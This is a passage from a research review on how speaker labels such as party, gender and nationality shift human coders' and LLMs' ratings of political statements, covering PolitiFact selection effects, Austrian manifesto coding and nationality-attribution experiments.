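PolitiFact doesn't choose statements at random, so the share of a party's checked statements that are false isn't a reliable estimate of the share among all its statements.

Suppose two parties each make 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false. The fact-checkers examine 45 true statements from each party, but 50 false ones from party A and only 30 from party B, perhaps because A's false statements are more outrageous or its speakers better known. Party A then has a 53% share of false ratings and party B has 40%, even though both are equally truthful. In terms of odds:

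odds of "false" among checked statements = odds of "false" among all statements × (chance that a false statement gets checked ÷ chance that a true one does)

In the example, the odds of "false" among all statements are 1 to 9 for both parties. Selection multiplies those odds by 10 for party A and by 6 for party B.

In the statements that Jeoung and colleagues used, the odds of a "false" rating are about twice as high for Republicans as for Democrats. If the selection factor were also twice as high for Republicans, it would explain the whole gap. If it were higher for Democrats, the true gap would be larger than the one in the ratings. We can't tell which is the case from the ratings alone, because they don't cover the statements that nobody checked.

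Card, Lin and Smith (2018), in *Politifact Language Audit*, looked at about 10,000 PolitiFact articles on Democratic and Republican politicians, with about 1.4 times as many on Republicans as on Democrats. Democrats received more than their share of the three "true" ratings (true, mostly true and half true), and Republicans received more than their share of the other three. The most common rating was "mostly true" for Barack Obama and "false" for Donald Trump. Card and colleagues say their analysis can't determine whether PolitiFact shows partisan bias in choosing or judging statements.

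PolitiFact has described in general terms how it chooses what to check. *When 'Fact-Checkers' Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations* (Graham, 2025), a hostile opinion column, quotes its audience chief, Ellen Hine, as writing that "we more often fact-check the party that holds power". That is a reasonable policy for journalists with limited time, but it means that the mix of statements can change with an election. Yet most of the articles that Card and colleagues studied date from Obama's presidency and still cover more Republicans. Card and colleagues suggest that PolitiFact's regional partnerships may be the reason, since these needn't be balanced between areas that the two parties control.

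*@Grok Is This True?* examines requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check posts on social media. Both Democrats and Republicans are more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts, and both chatbots rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. The study used real requests and didn't swap author labels, so the difference could come from the posts, the users' choices, the chatbots, or all three.

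### Leaving the speaker out

Pelrine and colleagues gave their classifiers only the statement, mainly because PolitiFact is selective about which claims it checks. It may check a politician's few controversial false claims and ignore many uncontroversial true ones. A classifier that learns from the resulting record may do well on other PolitiFact statements and badly on the rest of what that politician says. They also point out that such records don't help with unknown speakers, such as newly created bot accounts, and that using them raises ethical issues. Buchholz adds that patterns tied to a speaker may change over time.

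Both teams beat earlier results without using the speaker. Buchholz trained a version of GPT-3 on the statements alone and reached 29.5% on the six classes, against 27.4% for Wang's network with all its metadata. Pelrine and colleagues merged the six classes into two, and GPT-4 got 68.2% right, compared with 62% for the best earlier classifier they considered comparable. Both gains come from better models, so adding the speaker might still have helped further.

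Knowing the speaker's name would surely help in judging some statements. "I said no to these big bank bailouts" is true of some politicians and false of others. In a newer collection of 1,957 PolitiFact claims, Pelrine and colleagues judged that 449 either couldn't be verified without missing context or couldn't be verified at all. Some of these contain no claim, but for others a name might supply the missing context. Party is much less useful, because knowing that the speaker was a Republican doesn't identify which Republican was speaking. This may partly explain why GPT-4's accuracy on Democrats' statements rose more when it was given the speaker's name than when it was given the party.

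Newer tests still include the speaker. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 LLMs thousands of PolitiFact claims and told them who made each one. Without web search or other outside material, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of statements in a class that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. When the prompt also included summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. The summaries stated PolitiFact's verdict, so much of the task became finding the right article. A model given such evidence has less need to rely on the speaker, so the author label probably matters most when that evidence is missing.

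### Changing the speaker's gender instead

Recent experiments with matched pairs have varied something other than the speaker's party. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues looked for political bias by replacing words in German claims with kinder or harsher ones that left the facts the same, which tests the effect of loaded language rather than of an author label.

The closest experiment to a party swap is by Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*. They took 8,243 LIAR statements and paired each with three versions of the speaker's job title, such as "Judge", "Male Judge" and "Female Judge". They removed statements that revealed the speaker's gender so that every version would be plausible. Six LLMs then judged each version true or false five times.

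The flip rate between any two versions of the title ranged from 5.8% for Qwen-3 14B to 23.6% for Llama-3.2 3B. GPT-4.1 Mini usually judged the statement "President Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves" to be true when it came from a male judge and false when it came from a female judge or a judge whose gender wasn't given. PolitiFact had rated the statement false.

Some of these flips must be run-to-run variation, because the models used their default settings, which normally pick words partly at random. Llama-3.2 3B looks especially noisy. Its flip rate was between 23.1% and 23.6% for all three pairs of titles, as one would expect if the title hardly mattered and the model's answers often varied by chance. Its net shift between men and women was also less than 3 points, so nearly all the flips cancelled out. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B consistently called men's statements false more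 often than women's, but the effect was small.

GPT-4.1 Mini's pattern is harder to attribute to noise. Its answers differed between the male and female titles for 6.5% of statements, but between the neutral title and either gendered one for more than 10%, so mentioning gender at all changed more answers than switching the gender did. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender terms may trigger the model's safety training and make it more consistent. Comparing only "male" and "female" would have missed the larger effect, just as comparing only "Democrat" and "Republican" could miss GPT-3.5's greater tendency to rate statements as true when they are attributed to a politician of either party.

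## Party names added to sentences from Austrian manifestos

Political scientists worried about the effect of party names before LLMs existed. They pay people, called coders, to read political texts and assign each sentence to a class. Coders normally know which party published the manifesto they are reading. If that knowledge biases their answers, the bias carries over to any classifier trained on those answers.

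To test whether party names change how people classify political text, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, randomly assigned party names to 200 sentences from Austrian manifestos and had ten coders classify them. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four LLMs the same sentences and instructions. Together, the two experiments let us compare LLMs with people who saw the same words under the same party names, which the truth ratings didn't.

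### Ten coders

The sentences concern immigration and integration and come from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed the party names, references to neighbouring sentences, and gender-sensitive language, which in German could hint at the party. Each sentence then got one of four party names, or none:

- the Greens, on the left
- the SPÖ (Social Democrats), centre-left
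- the ÖVP (People's Party), centre-right
- the FPÖ (Freedom Party), far right

One sentence reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." With a party name added, it becomes, for example, "We Greens stand for…" or "We Social Democrats stand for…". The author label is inside the sentence here, so the versions differ only by a word or two.

The coders had to decide whether each sentence took a positive or negative stance on immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear. They were not asked whether they agreed with it. Their instructions, for example, counted acceptance of refugees as positive and demands for less immigration as negative.

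The Green name made coders more likely to answer "positive", and the FPÖ name made them more likely to answer "negative". The SPÖ and ÖVP names had no detectable effect. (The paper's abstract has the FPÖ result the wrong way round, but the estimates are clear.)

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders use the party as a shortcut when a sentence is ambiguous, but the party name need not have a stronger effect on these sentences. In their online appendix, they estimate the effect of the Green name, compared with the SPÖ's, on an underlying scale of positivity. The effect is 0.95 for clearly negative sentences, 0.50 for ambiguous ones and 0.64 for clearly positive ones, and the differences could be due to chance. Ambiguous sentences are closer to the boundary between codes, so an effect of the same size changes their coding more easily.

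The appendix also gives the source of some sentences. The one about a modern and objective policy is from the Greens, though any of the four parties could have written it. Others are harder to attribute to a different party. For example, a demand to immediately abolish the special rights of Turkish citizens would be startling from the Greens. But the parties aren't always predictable. One sentence from the FPÖ supports successful integration for foreigners already living in Austria.

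### Four LLMs and 40,000 answers

Each coder saw each sentence in only one version, because someone who has just read a sentence attributed to the Greens can hardly judge it afresh when it is attributed to the FPÖ. An LLM in a new session has no memory of the last one, so Vallejo Vera and Driggers could show every model all 200 sentences in all five versions. This gives true matched pairs and a blind condition for each.

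The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta. They set the models' "temperature" to zero to turn off random word choice, and ran every prompt ten times to measure the variation that remained. This produced 40,000 answers, which they reduced to 4,000 for the main analysis by taking the majority answer to each prompt.

The study estimated the effect of each party name using ordered logistic regression, a method for answers that have a natural order, here negative, neutral and positive. The method treats each answer as the result of a hidden score, which is the sum of a fixed amount for the party name, other known influences such as which model is answering, and random noise. A score below a lower cut-off gives "negative", a score above an upper cut-off gives "positive", and anything in between gives "neutral". The regression finds the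 amounts and cut-offs that best fit the actual answers.

For the LLMs as a group, the Green name was worth 0.56. A coefficient like this one multiplies the odds of a more positive answer, and *e*^0.56 is about 1.75. Without a party name the odds of "positive" were about 42 to 58. Multiplied by 1.75, they become 56 to 44. The same arithmetic with the published coefficients and cut-offs gives the rest:

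| Party name | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 25.7% | 41.8% |
| Greens | 21.6% | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| SPÖ | 26.9% | 24.6% | 48.5% |
| ÖVP | 34.5% | 25.8% | 39.7% |
| FPÖ | 49.7% | 24.3% | 25.9% |

The Green name raised the share of "positive" answers by 13.9 percentage points, and the FPÖ name raised the share of "negative" answers by 17.2. These are net shifts, so more answers may have changed than the figures show. The share of "positive" answers differs by 30 points between the Green and FPÖ versions of the same sentences. The SPÖ name raised the "positive" share by 6.7 points. The ÖVP name had an effect of only about 2 points, which is within the margin of error here but not in a regression that accounts for differences between sentences.

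### Are LLMs swayed more than people?

Vallejo Vera and Driggers concluded in 2024 that party names affect LLMs more than human coders. Their main evidence was that the Green name raised "positive" ratings by 22 points among the human coders and by 45.6 points among the LLMs. But they also give the LLM increase as 13.9 points, less than a third of 45.6, for the same name, models and 4,000 answers.

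The 13.9 figure is an average over all 200 sentences, many of which are so clearly for or against immigration that no party name could change the answer. The 45.6 figure comes from a regression that gives each sentence its own starting score, and applies to a hypothetical sentence exactly in the middle of the range. Without a party name, the LLMs would call that sentence neutral 77% of the time and positive 14%. With the Green name, they would call it positive 60% of the time.

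Both figures can be right. Suppose 30 of every 100 sentences are borderline, and adding the Green name raises the chance of "positive" by 46 percentage points for each of those but doesn't change it for the other 70. The average increase across all 100 is then 13.8 points.

The 22 points for people also describe a sentence in the middle, so the figure to compare them with is 45.6, not 13.9. Even that comparison has a problem, because the hidden score has no natural unit and the regression measures everything in units of the leftover noise. If a party name moved people and LLMs by the same amount, but people's answers scattered twice as widely for other reasons, the coefficient for people would be half as big. People's answers surely did scatter more, since they came from ten individuals who each answered once, whereas each LLM answer was the majority of ten nearly identical runs.

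For the LLMs, the coefficient for the Green party's name is 0.56 when the regression treats differences between sentences as noise and 2.19 when it accounts for them, even though the models' behaviour is the same in both cases.

Dividing one coefficient by another from the same regression gets rid of the unit. These are the estimates for people and LLMs from regressions that account for the sentence, with standard errors in brackets:

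| Party name | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 (0.20) | 2.19 (0.17) |
| SPÖ | 0.00 (0.20) | 1.03 (0.15) |
| ÖVP | −0.09 (0.20) | −0.37 (0.15) |
| FPÖ | −0.80 (0.20) | −2.77 (0.17) |

For LLMs, the SPÖ name had 47% of the effect of the Green name. If the proportion were the same for people, the SPÖ coefficient would be 0.50, which is two and a half standard errors from the 0.00 in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's data. So the LLMs probably reacted to the SPÖ name in a way that people didn't.

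The ÖVP's effect was 13% of the FPÖ's for LLMs and 11% for people. It was statistically significant for LLMs and not for people, but that may be only because the LLM estimates are more precise relative to their size. The result therefore supports the claim that centre parties sway LLMs, but doesn't establish that they don't sway people.

The FPÖ name also had a bigger effect than the Green name on LLMs and a smaller one on people, but the human estimates are too uncertain for this difference to be strong evidence on its own.

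Percentages averaged over all the sentences can also be compared, because they count answers. For people, the online appendix allows a rough estimate. It lists the variation between sentences as 7.1, apparently a variance, in units where the noise has a variance of 1, so the total is 8.1. Dividing the appendix's coefficients and cut-offs by √8.1, or about 2.85, converts an effect on one middling sentence into an average over all of them. By this estimate, the Green name raised the share of "positive" answers by about 9 percentage points, and the FPÖ name raised the share of "negative" answers by between 5 and 6. For the LLMs, the increases were 13.9 and 17.2 points.

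So the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that on average these four LLMs responded more to the party name than the coders did, and much more to the FPÖ's. It doesn't support the claim that the Green name has twice as much influence on LLMs.

### The published version

The journal version, *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), no longer includes the comparison between 22 and 45.6 but keeps the figures of 13.9 and 17.2. One set of human coefficients is smaller in magnitude than before (0.96 instead of 1.18 for the Greens, −0.75 instead of −0.92 for the FPÖ), but the pattern is the same. The abstract now describes only "some LLMs", rather than LLMs in general, as reacting to centre parties.

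Vallejo Vera and Driggers replaced the old comparison with a single regression that included both people and LLMs, and estimated how each party name affected each group. The two Llama models reacted more strongly to the Green name than people or the OpenAI models did. All four models reacted more strongly to the FPÖ name than people did, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were 26.8 and 24.9 points more likely than people to be swayed towards "negative" by it. However, the OpenAI models were already more negative than people when no party was named. If the figures compare how often each answered "negative" under the FPÖ name, part of the gap is not due to the name.

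When a model had called a sentence negative in the blind condition, it almost always did so again under the FPÖ name, while people did so only about 80% of the time. This comparison is unfair to people, because each model was compared with itself, whereas different coders saw the sentence with and without the FPÖ name. The gap is therefore not good evidence that models are more rigid than people.

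The direction of the changes is more convincing evidence. Of the sentences that GPT-4o called neutral in the blind condition, 18% became positive with the SPÖ name added and none became negative. People's answers changed in both directions at similar rates, as ordinary disagreement between coders would produce.

### Agreement between runs, models and people

Vallejo Vera and Driggers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff considers 0.8 satisfactory and anything under 0.67 poor.

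| Who is compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Ten runs of the same Llama model | close to 1 |
| Ten runs of GPT-3.5 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 0.55 |
| All four models | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 and people | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o and people | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 and people | 0.56 |

The models were far more consistent with themselves than with one another, so run-to-run variation can't explain the effects of the party names, least of all for the Llama models. A researcher who relied on a single model would get repeatable answers, but they would differ quite a bit from another model's. Much of this disagreement was present even without party names. GPT-4o labelled sentences neutral more often than the other models, and GPT-3.5 did so less often. One sentence proposes a yearly assessment of how many immigrants Austria needs and with what qualifications. The LLMs labelled it neutral but people labelled it negative,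 perhaps because Austrians have often heard such proposals from opponents of immigration.

GPT-4o's agreement with people also depended on the party name, with an alpha of 0.68 under the SPÖ name and 0.37 under the FPÖ name. This is consistent with GPT-4o reacting too strongly to the FPÖ. Part of the drop may come from the measure, because alpha gives less credit for agreement when most answers are in the same class.

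The LLMs' low agreement with the human coders doesn't show that the LLMs were wrong. The experiment has no independent record of what each sentence meant, and the party names also swayed the coders.

### An explanation from the training text

Vallejo Vera and Driggers argue that if the FPÖ's name often appears near hostile statements about foreigners in the training text, the model will associate the two, and the association will influence its answer when the sentence itself provides little evidence. On this account, the model relies on expectations about the party in a way similar to the human coders, but it learned them from text.

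If party names work through expectations about the parties' positions, they should matter less on subjects where the parties have no well-known positions. To test this, Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same names to 200 statements from Austrian press releases and parliamentary debates, mostly on less divisive matters. The differences between the parties disappeared.

Two models' answers shifted when a party was named, whichever party it was. GPT-3.5 became more likely to answer "negative" and GPT-4o less likely. Similarly, GPT-3.5 was more likely to judge a claim true when it came with the name of either American party. Testing an invented party name would show how much of the Austrian effect comes from the mere presence of a name, but the immigration experiment didn't include one.

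Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect, and the Green and SPÖ names increased "positive" labels slightly more than under the original instructions. The same happened when the models had to answer as an average citizen or a poorly informed one. Relying on such an instruction as a safeguard would be risky.

None of this proves that the training text is responsible. Developers also train their models on people's ratings of their answers, which could have made the models respond more cautiously to far-right parties whatever the training text contained. Vallejo Vera and Driggers acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data, so they can't say how much of the effect their explanation accounts for.

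### Party leaders and a newer model

All four of these models are from 2024 or earlier. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that anyone can download. They collected 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez of the centre-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX. They replaced the leaders' and parties' names with placeholders, then gave the model each post four times, once with no author and once attributed to each leader.

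Unlike the Austrian task, this one had the model play 791 invented people, each with a short biography and a profile of values, and answer whether that person would support the post, reject it or be neutral. A different answer therefore shows a change in approval, and the model's interpretation of the post may have been the same each time.

The answers were scored from −1 for "reject" to +1 for "support". The average score fell by 0.10 when the post carried Sánchez's or Feijóo's name and by 0.19 when it carried Abascal's. Abascal's name changed more than a third of the answers: 25.0% became less supportive and 10.4% became more supportive.

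Sánchez's and Feijóo's names have equal effects overall only because opposite reactions from the left and right cancel out. In a separate question, Yeste and colleagues had asked each invented person for a position on the left–right scale. Those on the left marked a post down by 0.05 for Sánchez's name and 0.12 for Feijóo's. Those on the right marked it down by 0.13 for Sánchez's and 0.05 for Feijóo's. The model never saw these positions when it judged the posts, so it must have inferred something like them from the biographies and values.

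Some of the penalty may be a reaction to names that don't fit the posts. A post that speaks for the government makes no sense coming from the opposition, and Yeste and colleagues used a keyword check to find that at least 46% of the posts were implausible under one of the names. The average penalty was between 0.07 and 0.09 when the name was the true author's and between 0.15 and 0.23 when it was implausible. These groups contain different posts, so the comparison is only suggestive. The same reaction could have occurred with the Austrian sentences, where the demand about Turkish citizens might have carried the Greens' name.

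The Spanish study also gives some indirect support to the training-text explanation. Yeste and colleagues compared the model's ranking of three leaders with monthly polls of Spanish voters. The model's training data ends in June 2024, and in all 23 polls up to that month its ranking matched that of left-wing, centrist and right-wing voters. Since January 2025 many right-wing voters have moved towards Abascal, and the model's ranking has matched theirs in only 4 of 20 polls. One would expect this of a model that learned about the leaders from older text, but a match is not a very demanding test because three names have only six possible orders.

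Right-wing party names had the strongest effect in both countries. This was also true for the parliamentary motions that Chen and colleagues used, where the drop in support for right-wing parties was larger and more consistent than any rise for left-wing ones. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in all three parliaments, but not every model did. Llama 2 7B became more supportive of motions from nearly every Spanish party, whatever its politics. Mistral 7B became less supportive of motions from nearly every Norwegian party, although it showed little of this with Dutch or Spanish ones.

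### The coders' own politics

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer changed the party name attached to the text. Other researchers have asked whether coders' own politics also affect their judgments, which would be a problem even if coders never saw a party name. *Whose truth is it anyway* reports an experiment in the Netherlands, repeated in the United States, in which coders' ideology and political knowledge affected how they judged political stances.

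The effect seems to depend on the task. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democratic, Republican and independent coders classified online comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their party made a difference when they identified the subject of a comment, but not when they judged whether somebody had been vaccinated or regretted it. Even on the subject, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other as well as the coders did overall (0.51 in both cases, on a scale similar to Krippendorff's alpha), so party evidently did not explain most of the disagreement.

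*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no sign that paid online workers favoured statements from their own political side when rating them for truth. The workers overrated statements from the Australian Labor Party much more than those from the Liberal Party, with average errors of 0.51 and 0.08. Because each party's statements were different, the gap could come from the statements themselves rather than the party names. Only swapping the names on the same statements could settle which it was.

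Such results don't generalize well across countries. Vallejo Vera and Driggers note that Webb Williams and colleagues found that gender made a difference among American coders but not Dutch ones. Webb Williams and colleagues recommend in *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* that researchers record who their coders are, whatever the task.

Human answers can still be useful for correcting an LLM. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) measured how much a news article's sentiment affected judgments of its ideology. For articles about elections and campaigns, the effect was 0.034 for a GPT model and 0.056 for a Llama model. For people it was 0.016, which was not statistically significant. After further training on human answers, the GPT model's effect fell to 0.009. The Austrian coders' answers would be less suitable for such training if the coders had seen the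 party names, because a model could learn from those answers to rely on the party name.

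## The same political statement attributed to people of different nationalities

A party has a programme, so its name is some evidence of what its members mean. Nationality is much weaker evidence, because people from the same country disagree about politics. Yet in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale found that stating the speaker's nationality can greatly change how far an LLM agrees with a political statement. They tested o3-mini from OpenAI, Grok 2 from xAI, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek Reasoner from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

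### 192,000 ratings

The models wrote the statements themselves. Germani and Spitale chose 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, climate policy and the war in Ukraine, and asked each model 50 times per topic for a paragraph on the right position to hold. This gave 4,800 statements.

Each model then rated every statement under ten conditions. One was blind. In four, the prompt attributed the statement to "a person" or to a person from China, France or the US. In the other five, it named an unspecified LLM or one of the four models. The model had to say how far it agreed, from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and briefly explain why. Four models, 4,800 statements and ten conditions make 192,000 ratings. (The scores below are out of 100.)

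In the blind condition, the average scores were above 90, whichever model had written the statements. These high scores are less surprising given that one of these models had called each statement the right position. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek Reasoner gave its own statements an average of 92 and Grok 2's an average of 56.

### When the author is "a person from China"

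All four models agreed less with the same statements when they were attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese model, whose average agreement fell by 6.18 points from the blind condition. Attributing the statements to "a person" had little effect on its own, so the nationality accounted for nearly all of the drop.

The falls were larger on the three topics in international politics, which were Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza:

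| Model | Change from blind, "a person from China" | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 | yes |
| Grok 2 | −14.22 | yes |
| Mistral | −4.51 | no |
| o3-mini | −2.64 | yes |

Mistral's scores fell more than o3-mini's, but the fall was not significant, probably because the test compares the ranking of the scores rather than their averages. Small drops across many statements change the ranking more than large drops in a few, so Mistral may have given much lower scores to only a few statements.

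Every topic has the same number of statements, so DeepSeek Reasoner's overall fall can be broken down by topic. International politics makes up an eighth of the collection but accounts for about half of the fall. The average fall on the other 21 topics was about 3.6 points. Within international politics, the score fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza, so it must have fallen by about 51 on Taiwan.

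Gaza was also an exception for Mistral, whose score for Chinese authors rose by 0.9 points. On that topic, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral marked down American authors instead, by 1.47 and 1.78 points respectively. Americans also did worst on healthcare, especially with Grok 2. On the environment, Germani and Spitale found no visible penalty for Chinese authors.

### Two judgments in one score

Germani and Spitale print several statements whose scores collapsed when a nationality was added:

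| Model and statement | "A person" | With a nationality |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner: Taiwan is a sovereign country | 85 | 0 (China) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner: Ukraine is right and Russia is wrong | 95 | 15 (China) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner: the media should be independent | 95 | 20 (China) |
| Grok 2: healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | 95 | 0 (US) |

DeepSeek Reasoner had written the Ukraine statement itself.

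The model's explanation for the Taiwan score of 85 described the argument as coherent apart from some neglect of "One-China policy complexities". Its explanation for the score of 0 was instead that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China.

Whether a statement is sound is a separate question from whether its stated author would be likely to make it. Perhaps few people in China would publicly call for Taiwan's independence, but that has no bearing on whether Taiwan ought to be independent. The model was prompted to rate how far it agreed with the text, so only the statement's soundness was relevant. An investigator looking for fake accounts might instead want to know how likely the author was to make the statement, and then a very low score could be right.

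The pattern of scores across topics is better evidence of how the models reached them than the models' own explanations, which are unreliable. Broadly, attributing a statement to a Chinese author lowered its score mainly where the statement clashed with the Chinese government's known position, and a statement supporting universal public healthcare lost points when attributed to an American. This suggests that the models were scoring how well a statement fit what such an author would say, since a general bias against Chinese authors should have lowered their scores on every topic. Germani and Spitale also conclude that the models expect people to share their government's views, and they don't think xenophobia is the cause.

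All four models also marked down Chinese authors on masks, lockdowns and vaccination mandates during a pandemic. It is harder to say what view a Chinese author would be expected to hold on these topics, so there may be a smaller, more general penalty in addition to the effect of expectations.

The experiment also cannot easily detect the opposite effect, in which a statement scores higher because it fits the author's nationality. A statement that starts at 95 can gain only five points, so any rise on Gaza had to be small. A better test would include statements that score low when no author is named, such as a defence of Beijing's claim to Taiwan. Attributing that defence to a Chinese author should raise its score if the models favour views that fit the author's nationality, but lower it if they are biased against Chinese authors.

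In some of the matched pairs, the label conflicts with the content, as it does in the Christmas greeting labelled "partisan". An LLM wrote every statement, so every human attribution was false, and some were also implausible. The implausible pairs are weak evidence of how a model treats what Chinese people usually write, most of which has nothing to do with Taiwan. But some people do write things that readers wouldn't expect from someone of their nationality, and a Chinese dissident who wrote the Taiwan statement would be the person most harmed by the score of 0.

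### How a change of score becomes a flip

The study reports agreement scores rather than classes, so it has no flip rate. If a program accepted any statement with a score of at least 50 and rejected the rest, all four statements in the table would flip from "accept" to "reject".

A drop of 6.18 points pushes a statement below 50 only if it scored between 50 and 56.18 in the blind condition, and few of these statements did.

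An average fall of about six points can nevertheless hide very different flip rates. Here are two invented cases, each with 100 statements that all score 93 when blind:

| What the label does | Average fall | Flips, cut-off at 50 | Flips, cut-off at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every statement to 87 | 6.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lowers seven statements to 5, leaves the rest alone | 6.2 | 7 | 7 |

Whether a change in score alters the program's decisions depends on the cut-off as well as the size of the change. A six-point drop would alter many decisions if the cut-off were just below most of the scores, but few if it were far from them. A program that accepted only statements scoring 90 or more would be very sensitive to small effects of nationality on texts like these.

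DeepSeek Reasoner's average score on Taiwan fell 51 points, from about 79 in the blind condition to about 28. With averages so far on either side of 50, flips were probably common. Germani and Spitale have published all their ratings, so anyone could count the flips, but they collected only one rating per statement, model and condition, so the count would include some run-to-run variation. That variation can't explain an average fall of 24 points over 600 statements, but it may have exaggerated individual examples that the researchers chose for being extreme.

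All four models date from early 2025 or before. Averages can still hide large effects in newer models. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) found that a Chinese surname in a filename changed the average score by only about 0.05 out of ten, but changed the scores of individual documents much more.

### Swapping countries in requests for help

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from somebody else. The system prompt, a block of background instructions, gave the user's country, and the request gave the nationality of the person or group who would be affected. The researchers then swapped the two. A separate LLM judged whether each answer was a refusal. Because this outcome has two classes, the results don't depend on a cut-off.

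When they swapped countries on the American side with countries on the Chinese side, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. This is a net shift, so Martorell and colleagues also looked at the individual changes. If *b* requests change to a refusal and *c* change to an answer, their measure of direction is

(*b* − *c*) ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The direction is 0 when the changes are balanced and 1 or −1 when they all go the same way. If 60 requests in 1,000 change to a refusal and 40 change to an answer, the net shift is only 2 points, but the direction is 0.2. The direction can therefore reveal a lean that looks trivial in the net shift. It can't replace the flip rate, because six changes against four would also give 0.2.

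On requests that would shift power, the models leaned one way or the other by 0.14 more than expected by chance. Swapping two neutral countries gave almost exactly the result expected by chance. When the US or an ally would lose power and no one would gain it, the odds of refusal were 17% lower than in the reverse case. American and Chinese models leaned the same way.

Most of the bias against the US came from the nationality of the person affected, which is part of the request's content and not an author label. But the models also refused more often when the user came from China or one of its allies, even for control requests that shifted nobody's power. Expectations about the Chinese government's views can't easily explain that, so it somewhat supports a general penalty.

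### When the model rejects the story

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) swapped the countries within a story. In one example, Russian forces bomb an apartment building in Eastville, an invented town, in 2028 and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the swapped version, Ukrainian forces do the same to Russian civilians. Seven models classified such acts under international law, rated their severity, and argued for each side. The study doesn't test author labels, because the countries are part of the text, but it has two controls that Germani and Spitale's study lacked.

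One control used invented countries and countries at peace with each other. When the models rated severity from 1 to 10, swapping countries in conflict or political tension changed the rating by 0.37 points on average, compared with 0.22 for this control. The change was therefore more than half as large even when there was little reason to favor either country. Most ratings were close to 10, which left little room for differences.

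The other control reworded the opening sentence and kept the countries the same. A second LLM scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 15. Compared with rewording alone, swapping countries in conflict or tension raised the score by 1.24 points, and swapping the control countries raised it by 0.57.

Some of the unevenness came from models rejecting one of the two stories. In 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, disputed the facts or a country's status in one version but not the other. Excluding the pairs in which it rejected a story lowered its unevenness score from 4.96 to 3.27. Telling it to assume that the stated facts were accurate also lowered the score. DeepSeek Reasoner reacted similarly to a Chinese supporter of Taiwan. In both cases, the model responds to a mismatch between the prompt and what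 it learned about the world instead of answering the question.

### Where the expectations come from

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used UN Security Council records to test whether LLMs' expectations about countries are accurate. In one test, the paper had four LLMs vote on 66 failed draft resolutions as the representative of each permanent member, and compared their answers with the real votes. Using a country's name is legitimate in this test, because the task is to predict how that country would vote. Even so, the models' votes for the Western members were more supportive than the real ones. In another test, the models had to guess who had vetoed a resolution that nobody had vetoed, and they named Russia far more often than the other permanent members.

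Vallejo Vera and Driggers suspected that associations in the training text caused the party-name effects in Austria. Germani and Spitale considered the same explanation for nationality and also mentioned post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to answer. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models before and after that stage. They gave the models an account of an incident between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably, swapping the names across 28 pairs of countries. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

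Six of the seven models shifted in the direction their developer's home region would suggest, but only Qwen ended up strongly in favour of China. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the earlier versions may have had preferences that a multiple-choice question didn't bring out. And favouring a country is different from expecting its citizens to agree with their government. DeepSeek Reasoner could have learned the One-China Principle in post-training as a rule for its own answers and then applied it to anyone described as Chinese. Another of Germani and Spitale's examples hints at this. When the prompt named DeepSeek Reasoner itself, "a LLM from China", as the author of a statement for Taiwan's independence, it gave the statement 0, again because of the One-China policy. It had given a very similar statement 50 when no author was named.

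## Detecting hate speech when the speaker's ethnicity is stated

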